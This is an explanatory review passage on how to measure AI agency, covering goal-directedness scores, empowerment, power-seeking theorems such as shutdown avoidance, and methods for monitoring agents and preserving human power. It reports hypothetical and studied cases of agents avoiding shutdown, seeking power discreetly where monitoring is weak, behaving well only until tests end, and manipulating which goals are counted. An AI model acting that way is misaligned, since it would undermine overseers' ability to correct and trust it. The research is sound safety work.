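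When the goal is unknown, the program searches a class of utility functions, such as those a neural network can represent, for the one that best predicts the agent's behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues tried this on a four-by-ten grid with a cliff along one edge. As they made the agent's moves more random, its scores fell towards 0 for both the known reward and the best-fitting utility function. When they enlarged the goal area, the score for the known reward fell, because reaching the goal became weaker evidence that the agent was trying to reach it. The score for the best-fitting utility function stayed high, because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, which fits a utility function that values only those squares.

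The result depends heavily on which outcomes the utility function may refer to. Every deterministic system is perfectly goal-directed towards its own actions, so MacDermott and colleagues note that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would reveal little. If the evaluator overlooks the variable that an agent is optimising for, the score may be far too low. The calculation also requires running different policies in the environment, and may be infeasible when the environment is large.

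Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or relief from hunger, and its behaviour may fit all three equally well. With two mice, each one's best move may depend on what it expects the other to do, so the evaluator must also make assumptions about their beliefs. MacDermott and colleagues disagree with this less than it seems, because they already treat MEG as the evidence that a chosen set of variables provides. Measuring influence in bits instead of measuring goals has the same difficulty, since someone still has to decide which outcomes count as different.

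### How fully language models use their abilities

A system may fail at a task because it can't do it or because it doesn't try hard enough. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two by comparing a model's performance with what its own abilities should allow:

GD = (R − R₀) / (R* − R₀)

The score is (R − R₀)/(R* − R₀), where R is the model's average reward, R₀ is the reward for acting at random, and R* is the reward expected if the model made full use of its abilities. If random choices built towers averaging 15 cm, the model's towers averaged 17 cm, and its abilities should have allowed 18 cm, the score would be 2/3. A weak model can score 1 if it makes full use of its abilities.

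To find R*, Everitt and colleagues tested each ability separately. In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using noisy measurements that it could repeat without limit. They first recorded the model's errors when it only had to estimate the height of one block. They then simulated 10,000 choices of blocks with errors of that size. Other tasks required dividing blocks into two towers of similar height, sometimes with random disruptions and irrelevant passages from Wikipedia.

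Most of the eight models fell short of their abilities. All of them took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only one part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, then measured each one once. GPT-4o was almost perfect at building a specified arrangement but did no better than other models when it also had to plan the arrangement. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its performance, but it still fell short of its abilities. The models ranked roughly the same across tasks, which suggests that the score reflects a fairly stable trait and not just the difficulty of each task.

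The method works only for tasks that divide into parts, and it assumes that models try harder on small tasks than on large ones. It also measures commitment only to the goal in the prompt, so a model that cut its work short to pursue a different goal would look unmotivated. The tested models date from April 2025 or earlier, and Everitt and colleagues couldn't test reasoning models systematically because these often invented the environment's replies, so the findings may not apply to current agents.

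In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that behaviour alone can't establish what an agent is pursuing. They had the model GPT-OSS-20B navigate text grids to a goal square. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference, as expected if the goal guides the agent. But when they added a key that opened nothing, the agent picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. An empowerment score could count this distraction as influence, because holding the key is distinguishable from not holding it. The researchers also trained probes, small networks that read information from a model's internal activity, and recovered the approximate positions of the agent and the goal, along with some of the agent's planned moves. Probes provide evidence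 about what the agent represents, which measurements of its actions and observations can't show directly.

### The choice of a reference frame

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that neither influence nor goals can identify an agent unless the observer first makes some choices. They take four conditions for agency from earlier work: an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue that goal.

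Whether a system meets each condition depends on a choice. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, where the stick can count as part of the person or part of the surroundings. Whether a system is the source of an action depends on which causes the observer includes. A rock could have the goal of rolling downhill unless some principle rules that out as trivial. Adaptation is also ambiguous, because a change in input can change a rule's output without changing the rule. The argument is philosophical, and its proponents leave a proof and a formal definition of a frame to future work.

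A language model's empowerment score can depend on where the boundary between agent and environment is drawn, even when the model sends the same commands with the same effects. Arghal and colleagues found that the probability of the model's chosen action approached 1 once it had written out its reasoning. If that reasoning counts as something the agent has observed, the action is almost certain and the effective empowerment is close to 0. If the reasoning counts as part of the agent, the action may be much less certain and the score higher. Similarly, if the random numbers used to select tokens come from outside the boundary, they count as observations, and what would have been empowerment becomes plasticity.

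A measurement can be useful even if it depends on a frame of reference. Speed depends on one, and people measure it without difficulty once they agree on the frame. For agency, the purpose of the evaluation can often settle the frame. A company reviewing a product would normally draw the boundary around everything it ships, including the sampling program and the tools. The existence of several plausible frames doesn't imply that the choice among them is arbitrary.

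### Agency as a profile

Another response is to stop looking for a single score. On 13 August 2026, *Nature* published an article by a Google DeepMind team that describes AI agents along four dimensions. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Google DeepMind团队Nature发文* (2026), summarises them as follows:

- **Autonomy** is how far a system can act without human instructions or control.
- **Efficacy** is its ability to perceive its environment and causally affect it.
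- **Goal complexity** is its ability to break down, coordinate and pursue complicated goals.
- **Generality** is the range of roles and tasks in which it can work.

These dimensions can vary separately. The Go program AlphaGo has more autonomy than ChatGPT-3.5 but less generality. A Waymo self-driving car is less general than Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools, but has more direct physical effects.

Empowerment is a poor measure of autonomy. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats autonomy as a design decision separate from capability and defines five levels by whether the user acts as operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. A very capable agent may need approval at every step, while a simple one may run unattended.

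Goal complexity and stability are also distinct from influence over observations. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes Chiappetta and Mahari's test of intentionality, in which purely reactive behaviour gets the lowest level for purpose. Higher levels require a stable goal, and the test includes attempts to redirect the system. Ignoring such an attempt is a sign of purpose, but it lowers the system's plasticity.

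Channel capacity could best inform efficacy, and 凤凰网 reports that the *Nature* article leaves measuring efficacy as empowerment to future work. Potential empowerment is the natural candidate, because efficacy also changes with the tools and permissions a system has, even when the model stays the same. But it would cover only part of efficacy, because the article's scale combines the degree of causal influence with the type of environment. Moderate control over physical surroundings can rank as high as strong control over a simulation, and capacity does not measure this difference in environment. AlphaGo's first move on an empty board has 361 options, or 8.5 bits, while the decision whether to brake a car has two, or 1 bit.

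## Whether high scores indicate dangerous power

The number of bits alone doesn't show how dangerous an agent is. Deciding whether to brake a car involves fewer options than choosing a move in Go, but it may have more serious consequences. There is still a theoretical reason to expect a link between high scores and dangerous power, because agents with very different goals may all benefit from having more options.

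### Why optimal agents keep options open

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. They represent each goal by a reward function R, which gives every state a number. V*(s) is the largest discounted total reward that any policy can expect from state s. Their measure, which they write as POWER, averages over a chosen distribution of reward functions:

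POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the current state, which the agent can no longer change. The factor in front converts the discounted total into an average per step.

Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, and the agent can move to any of k states and stay there. An optimal agent picks the best of the k, whose reward averages k/(k + 1). With one reachable state, POWER is 0.5 and empowerment is 0 bits. With four states they are 0.8 and 2 bits, and with 1,024 they are 0.999 and 10 bits. Both measures rise with the number of options, but POWER levels off because the thousandth option is rarely much better than the best of the others.

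Empowerment and POWER can also differ on which situation gives more control. Suppose an agent enters one of two rooms and then leaves by one of two doors. In the first building, each room leads only to its own door. In the second, both rooms lead to both doors. In either building the agent can reach two places after one step and two after the next, so its empowerment over the final state is 1 bit at each horizon. POWER is higher in the second building, where the agent can choose the door independently of the room. Turner and colleagues use a similar pair of environments to argue for POWER, although they accept that empowerment could be adjusted to measure the whole path, which would give 1 bit for the first building and 2 bits for the second.

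Their theorems show that if the futures available from one state include a copy of those available from another, the first state has at least as much POWER for most reward functions. Under some further conditions on the environment, moving towards the larger set of futures is also optimal for most reward functions.

The theorems define "most" by taking any reward function and counting over all the ways of redistributing its values among the states. Suppose a reward function gives 1 to a single final state and 0 to nine others. There are ten ways to place the 1, and if one of the ten states is shutdown, a far-sighted agent does best to avoid shutdown in nine of them. In Pac-Man, dying leads to one "game over" state, while staying alive leaves thousands of possible end states within reach. Staying alive is therefore optimal for most reward functions, even though few of them resemble the game's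 real score.

These results assume an optimal agent in a finite environment that it observes completely. Turner and colleagues point out that learned policies are rarely optimal, and that the theorems don't prove that a superintelligent system would seek power. They only conjecture that far-sighted agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

Even an optimal agent doesn't always head for the state with the most POWER. In one of their examples, a move north gives access to three final states, and a move north-east gives access to only two of them. With uniform random rewards, the state to the north has a POWER of 3/4 and the state to the north-east has 2/3. But north is a detour for most reward functions, so it is optimal with a probability of only 1/3.

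Like potential empowerment, POWER counts things an agent could do only by luck. Some policy picks the winning lottery ticket, but we wouldn't say that the buyer has the power to win. Turner and colleagues therefore define a version that uses the best policy the agent knows. In their example, an environment has five final states, two of which can be reached only by finding one particular action among an astronomical number. With uniform rewards, the score is 1/2 for an agent that acts at random, 3/4 for one that has found the three easy states and 5/6 for one that has found all five.

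### From useful power to dangerous power

An agent may find power useful without pursuing it, and may pursue it without doing anything catastrophic. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the case for existential risk depends on agents pursuing power in catastrophic ways, and that the theorems don't show they will. Money would help most people with most of their goals, but few would rob a bank to get it, because they also care about other people and the law. Similarly, an agent could put itself in the best position to achieve its goal, and that goal could be to save whales. Thorstad also cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argues that disempowering humanity might reduce an agent's options by leaving it fewer others to interact with.

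Thorstad also objects to predicting an agent's behaviour by counting states. Suppose engineers replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states where the agent counts sheep and can never leave. If there are 91 such states and nine other final states, all with independent random rewards, the best state is in Dreamland 91 per cent of the time. The theorems would then imply that most agents choose to count sheep. If that seems absurd, it is because a sensible agent would value all the sheep-counting states about equally. But in that case the number of states is a poor guide to what an agent will do, which also makes the argument about shutdown much weaker.

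Thorstad adds that an agent acts on the rewards it has, not on rearrangements of them. The count predicts behaviour only if training is about equally likely to produce each rearrangement. Turner and colleagues concede that designers try to specify good rewards, but warn that it may be hard to find rewards that give no incentive to seek power.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends a weaker form of the claim. Tarsney models an agent that maximises expected utility, with a utility function drawn at random so that no outcome is favoured in advance. Power is useful for most such agents, but in many situations nobody can rank the options by power without knowing something about the agent's goals. The claim gives stronger predictions when an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, since an option that allows almost any outcome suits almost any goal.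 Empowerment gives every option a number, so it always ranks two options, but where ranking by power depends on the agent's goals, the empowerment ranking need not match what most agents would prefer.

These objections weaken the theorems as predictions of catastrophe. There is still a more modest reason to measure options, since an agent whose goals are unknown may find them useful. The objections also show that the measurement must distinguish useful options from useless ones.

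### A chain from attainment to empowerment

In *Goal Revelation as a Bridge*, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues relate empowerment to a measure of goal attainment called individual power, which comes from *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*. Their setting is a person assisted by a robot that doesn't know the person's goal, but the mathematics would also apply to an AI agent with a list of candidate goals. For each goal g, the capability C(g) is the probability that the person would attain g if they pursued it, with an optional discount for delay. Individual power is:

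I(s) = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ, over all candidate goals g

The exponent ζ is at least 1 and controls how much the measure favours reliable success. Someone who is certain to attain whichever of two goals they choose has 1 bit of individual power. Someone with a 50% chance of attaining whichever of four goals they choose also has 1 bit if ζ = 1, but 0 bits if ζ = 2.

The main theorem puts four quantities in order:

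floor set by attainment ≤ goal revelation ≤ directed information ≤ empowerment

Goal revelation is the mutual information between the person's goal and the resulting trajectory, which measures how much an observer could learn about the goal by watching what happens. The theorem assumes that the person is equally likely to hold any of N goals. For the floor, it also assumes that no trajectory satisfies two goals and that no goal is already satisfied at the start.

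The floor comes from Fano's inequality, which limits how uncertain an observer can remain after guessing correctly with a given frequency. Here the observer guesses whichever goal the person attained. The guess is wrong with probability at most P = 1 − 2^I/N, which gives:

goal revelation ≥ log₂ N − h(P) − P log₂(N − 1)

h(P) is the entropy of an event with probability P. If a person can achieve each of four goals 90 per cent of the time and ζ = 1, then P is 0.1 and the floor is 2 − 0.47 − 0.16 = 1.37 bits. The floor falls to 0 when P reaches the error rate of blind guessing, (N − 1)/N.

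Directed information is at least as large as goal revelation because a goal can affect the world only through the person's actions. If the earlier states and all the actions so far are known, also knowing the goal does not help predict the next state. James Massey proved the general result, known as Massey's converse, for channels with feedback. Ordinary mutual information does not work for this step of the proof. Suppose a person watches a random event and then announces whether it matched their goal. The announcement and the event together reveal something about the goal, although the person did not influence the event.

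The last step holds because empowerment is a maximum over all behaviours, including the person's own behaviour averaged over their possible goals.

### Ten switches and four crossed wires

The chain guarantees that a person who can reliably attain many goals has substantial empowerment. The converse can fail in two places, so a person with substantial empowerment may not be able to reliably attain many goals.

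Suppose a person wants one of four things: light, heat, food or water. The controls for all four don't work. The person also has a panel of ten working switches, but it affects nothing they care about. If only the panel's final setting counts, the panel has 2¹⁰ possible settings and gives the person 10 bits of empowerment. The person keeps trying the broken controls, so their actions have no effect and they don't get what they want.

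Now suppose the panel is gone and the four controls work, but someone has crossed the wires. A request for light brings heat, a request for heat brings food, a request for food brings water, and a request for water brings light. An observer who knows the wiring can still identify every request from its result, so goal revelation remains 2 bits.

| Controls | Empowerment (bits) | Goal revelation (bits) | Goals attained |
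|---|---|---|---|
| Four working controls | 2 | 2 | 100% |
| Ten irrelevant switches, four dead controls | 10 | 0 | 0% |
| Four controls with crossed wires | 2 | 2 | 0% |

An assistant that maximised the person's empowerment would choose the switches over the working controls. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that this preference can be arbitrarily strong. In their example, at each of three steps a person can flip one of seven useless toggles or wait, which gives 3 log₂ 8 = 9 bits. The alternative lets the person enter one of four desired rooms at any of the three steps, or enter none, which makes 13 possible trajectories and log₂ 13 ≈ 3.70 bits. An assistant that maximised goal revelation would avoid the toggles but couldn't tell the working controls from the crossed ones.

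The crossed wires are a fault only while the person keeps using the controls the old way. Someone who learned the new wiring could reach every goal again, with the same 2 bits of revelation, but learning can't fix the useless switches.

*Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* describes the same danger for agents that seek their own empowerment. They may spend all their time flipping a switch with many settings. The paper suggests giving them a limited supply of energy, so that they lose control unless they leave the switch to recharge. That might produce more varied behaviour, but it doesn't correct the score of an agent that has both energy and the switch.

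To see how often the measures agree in less contrived cases, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues grouped the 50,000 random situations described earlier into 1,000 environments of 50 states each. The floor averaged 0.274 bits, a little over half of the average goal revelation. The same state scored highest on both empowerment and goal revelation in 57.8 per cent of environments, and on both goal revelation and the floor in 41.8 per cent. Chance alone would produce 2 per cent agreement, so the measures are clearly related.

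The rankings as a whole were more similar. Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.75 between empowerment and goal revelation. It was 0.58 between empowerment and the floor, which in these simulations ranks states in the same order as individual power. The correlation between empowerment and goal revelation fell from 0.86 with three outcomes and four actions to 0.70 with eight outcomes and twelve actions. The design also favoured agreement, since no wires were crossed and every outcome was somebody's possible goal, whereas a computer has many settings that nobody cares about.

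### Stakes, beliefs and restraint

An agent that can set a document in any of 16 fonts has 4 bits of control over the font. If it can also approve or refuse a bank transfer, it gains one more bit, whether the transfer is for ten pounds or ten million. Four of its five bits still come from the choice of font. Song and colleagues concede that more options need not mean more capability. In a salary negotiation, for example, one strong job offer is worth more than several poor ones.

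They also acknowledge that empowerment doesn't capture indirect influence over the beliefs and decisions of others. Like the agent that never observes the effects of its e-mails, an agent that makes an argument may observe only a polite reply, even if the argument changes a vote or a purchase weeks later. Including people's responses in the channel would help, but it would also count trivial influence. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* describes two agents that exchange arbitrary messages and respond predictably to each other. If one agent can send any of eight messages and the other always echoes them, the sender has 3 bits of empowerment even though the messages are meaningless.

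Restraint causes a different error. Suppose an agent can delete a company's only backup but does so in one run out of a thousand. Its potential empowerment over the backup is 1 bit, but its effective empowerment is about 0.01 bits. If it never deletes the backup during testing, its effective empowerment is 0, whether it would never delete it or is waiting for the tests to end.

Training against a high score could make this worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that penalizing the power-seeking that developers observe might inadvertently reward an agent for seeking power discreetly, or where monitoring is weak. This argument is based on incentives rather than experiments, but it applies to any measure that depends on observed behaviour.

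Potential empowerment avoids the problem of restraint, but it measures only the options an agent has, not whether the agent wants them. Song and colleagues note that high empowerment doesn't necessarily mean that an agent is power-seeking. For example, an administrator's account gives an agent the same options whether it asked for the account or would willingly give it up. Turner and colleagues define one action as seeking more POWER than another if it leads, on average, to states with more POWER. An evaluator could adapt this by offering an agent several ways to finish the same task and checking whether it repeatedly chooses the one that leaves it with the most access.

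### Three possible repairs

An evaluator could weight outcomes by their stakes. POWER already allows this, because the evaluator chooses which reward functions to average over. Suppose the reward depends only on whether the transfer goes through, and each of the two results gets a random reward drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. An agent that controls the transfer then scores 2/3 and one that doesn't scores 1/2, whether or not it can also choose fonts. Multiplying the rewards by the sum of money would also distinguish a transfer of ten pounds from one of ten million. But someone has to decide in advance what matters, which empowerment was supposed to avoid.

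Restricting the measured variables requires less detail. The evaluator could count only changes to bank balances, permissions and running programs. The Crafter experiment similarly counted only the inventory, and it produced agents that gathered resources. This excludes fonts from the score but still treats all transfers alike, and it misses any route to power that the evaluator left off the list, such as persuasion.

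Song and colleagues propose watching for sudden rises in the score, like the one they found when an agent entered a valid password. A person would need to follow up each alarm, since Qwen's score also rose when it left the test site, apparently out of confusion. This method could also miss power that grows slowly. If an agent can act through one account at a time, going from one account to two adds 1 bit, while going from 1,000 to 1,001 adds about 0.0014 bits, so a monitor would have to track the total as well as sudden rises.

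### Measuring the power that people keep

Some researchers apply these measures to people instead of AI systems, with the aim of keeping the score high. Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, trained coding assistants to write the predictable parts of a program and then stop, so that the programmer makes the important decisions. Their method, Empower, needs only existing programs:

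1. Cut a program at a random point.
2. Use a language model to calculate the probability of the text that the human wrote next.
3. Find the longest continuation whose total probability stays above a threshold.
4. Train the assistant to produce that continuation and stop there.

With a threshold of one half, for example, the continuation could include six tokens with a probability of 0.9 each, but a seventh would lower their combined probability to 0.48. A single token with a probability of 0.2 would end it. The reasoning is that predictable text carries little information about the future, so a person who has to type it has little empowerment while doing so.

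In a study with 18 programmers, 78 per cent preferred an assistant trained by Empower to a strong baseline. The assistant made 38 per cent fewer suggestions, but the programmers accepted them 31 per cent more often and later deleted 26 per cent fewer of the accepted characters. In a separate test, a language model played the programmer on difficult coding problems. Its success rate was on average 192 per cent higher with assistants trained by Empower than with assistants fine-tuned in the ordinary way on human-written code.

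These results are good for an assistant trained without human feedback, but they don't show that the programmers had more power. Ellis and colleagues use the probability of a text as a rough stand-in for empowerment and don't measure what the programmers could do afterwards. The method also has a version of the font problem, because either an unusual variable name or an important design decision can end a suggestion.

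Helping one person may also harm another. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues cite work by Claire Yang and co-authors, who found that an assistant maximising one person's empowerment reduced a bystander's in 27 to 56 per cent of randomly generated environments.

For systems already in use, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues propose an estimate based on interaction logs. It needs the share of sessions in which users got what they wanted, p, and the average number of candidate goals that a session satisfied, whether intended or not. Dividing that average by the number of candidate goals gives q, the success rate to expect by chance. Then:

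goal revelation ≥ p log₂(p/q) + (1 − p) log₂((1 − p)/(1 − q))

Suppose there are ten possible goals, each session satisfies one of them on average, and users get what they want 80 per cent of the time. The lower bound is then 1.97 bits. If the success rate falls to 50 per cent and each session still satisfies one goal on average, the bound falls to 0.74 bits. Unlike the lower bound from Fano's inequality, this bound allows goals to overlap and doesn't require knowing what would have happened if users had wanted something else.

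The bound measures how much outcomes depend on what people want, which can differ from how often they get it. If a service gives everyone the same result, and that result satisfies eight goals out of ten, the success rate is 80 per cent but the bound is 0. The bound rises again as the success rate falls below chance. If no user in the ten-goal example ever got what they wanted, the bound would be 0.15 bits, because the outcome would still rule out one goal. An operator therefore needs to check the success rate as well as the bound.

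The logs must also record what users were trying to do, but they usually record only what users did. If users stop asking for things that a system has made impossible, the recorded success rate can rise while the users' power shrinks. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues recommend the estimate only for monitoring, because a system rewarded for a high value could learn to corrupt the measurement. They don't regard individual power as a safe objective either, since a robot that maximised it could manipulate the choice of which goals to count.
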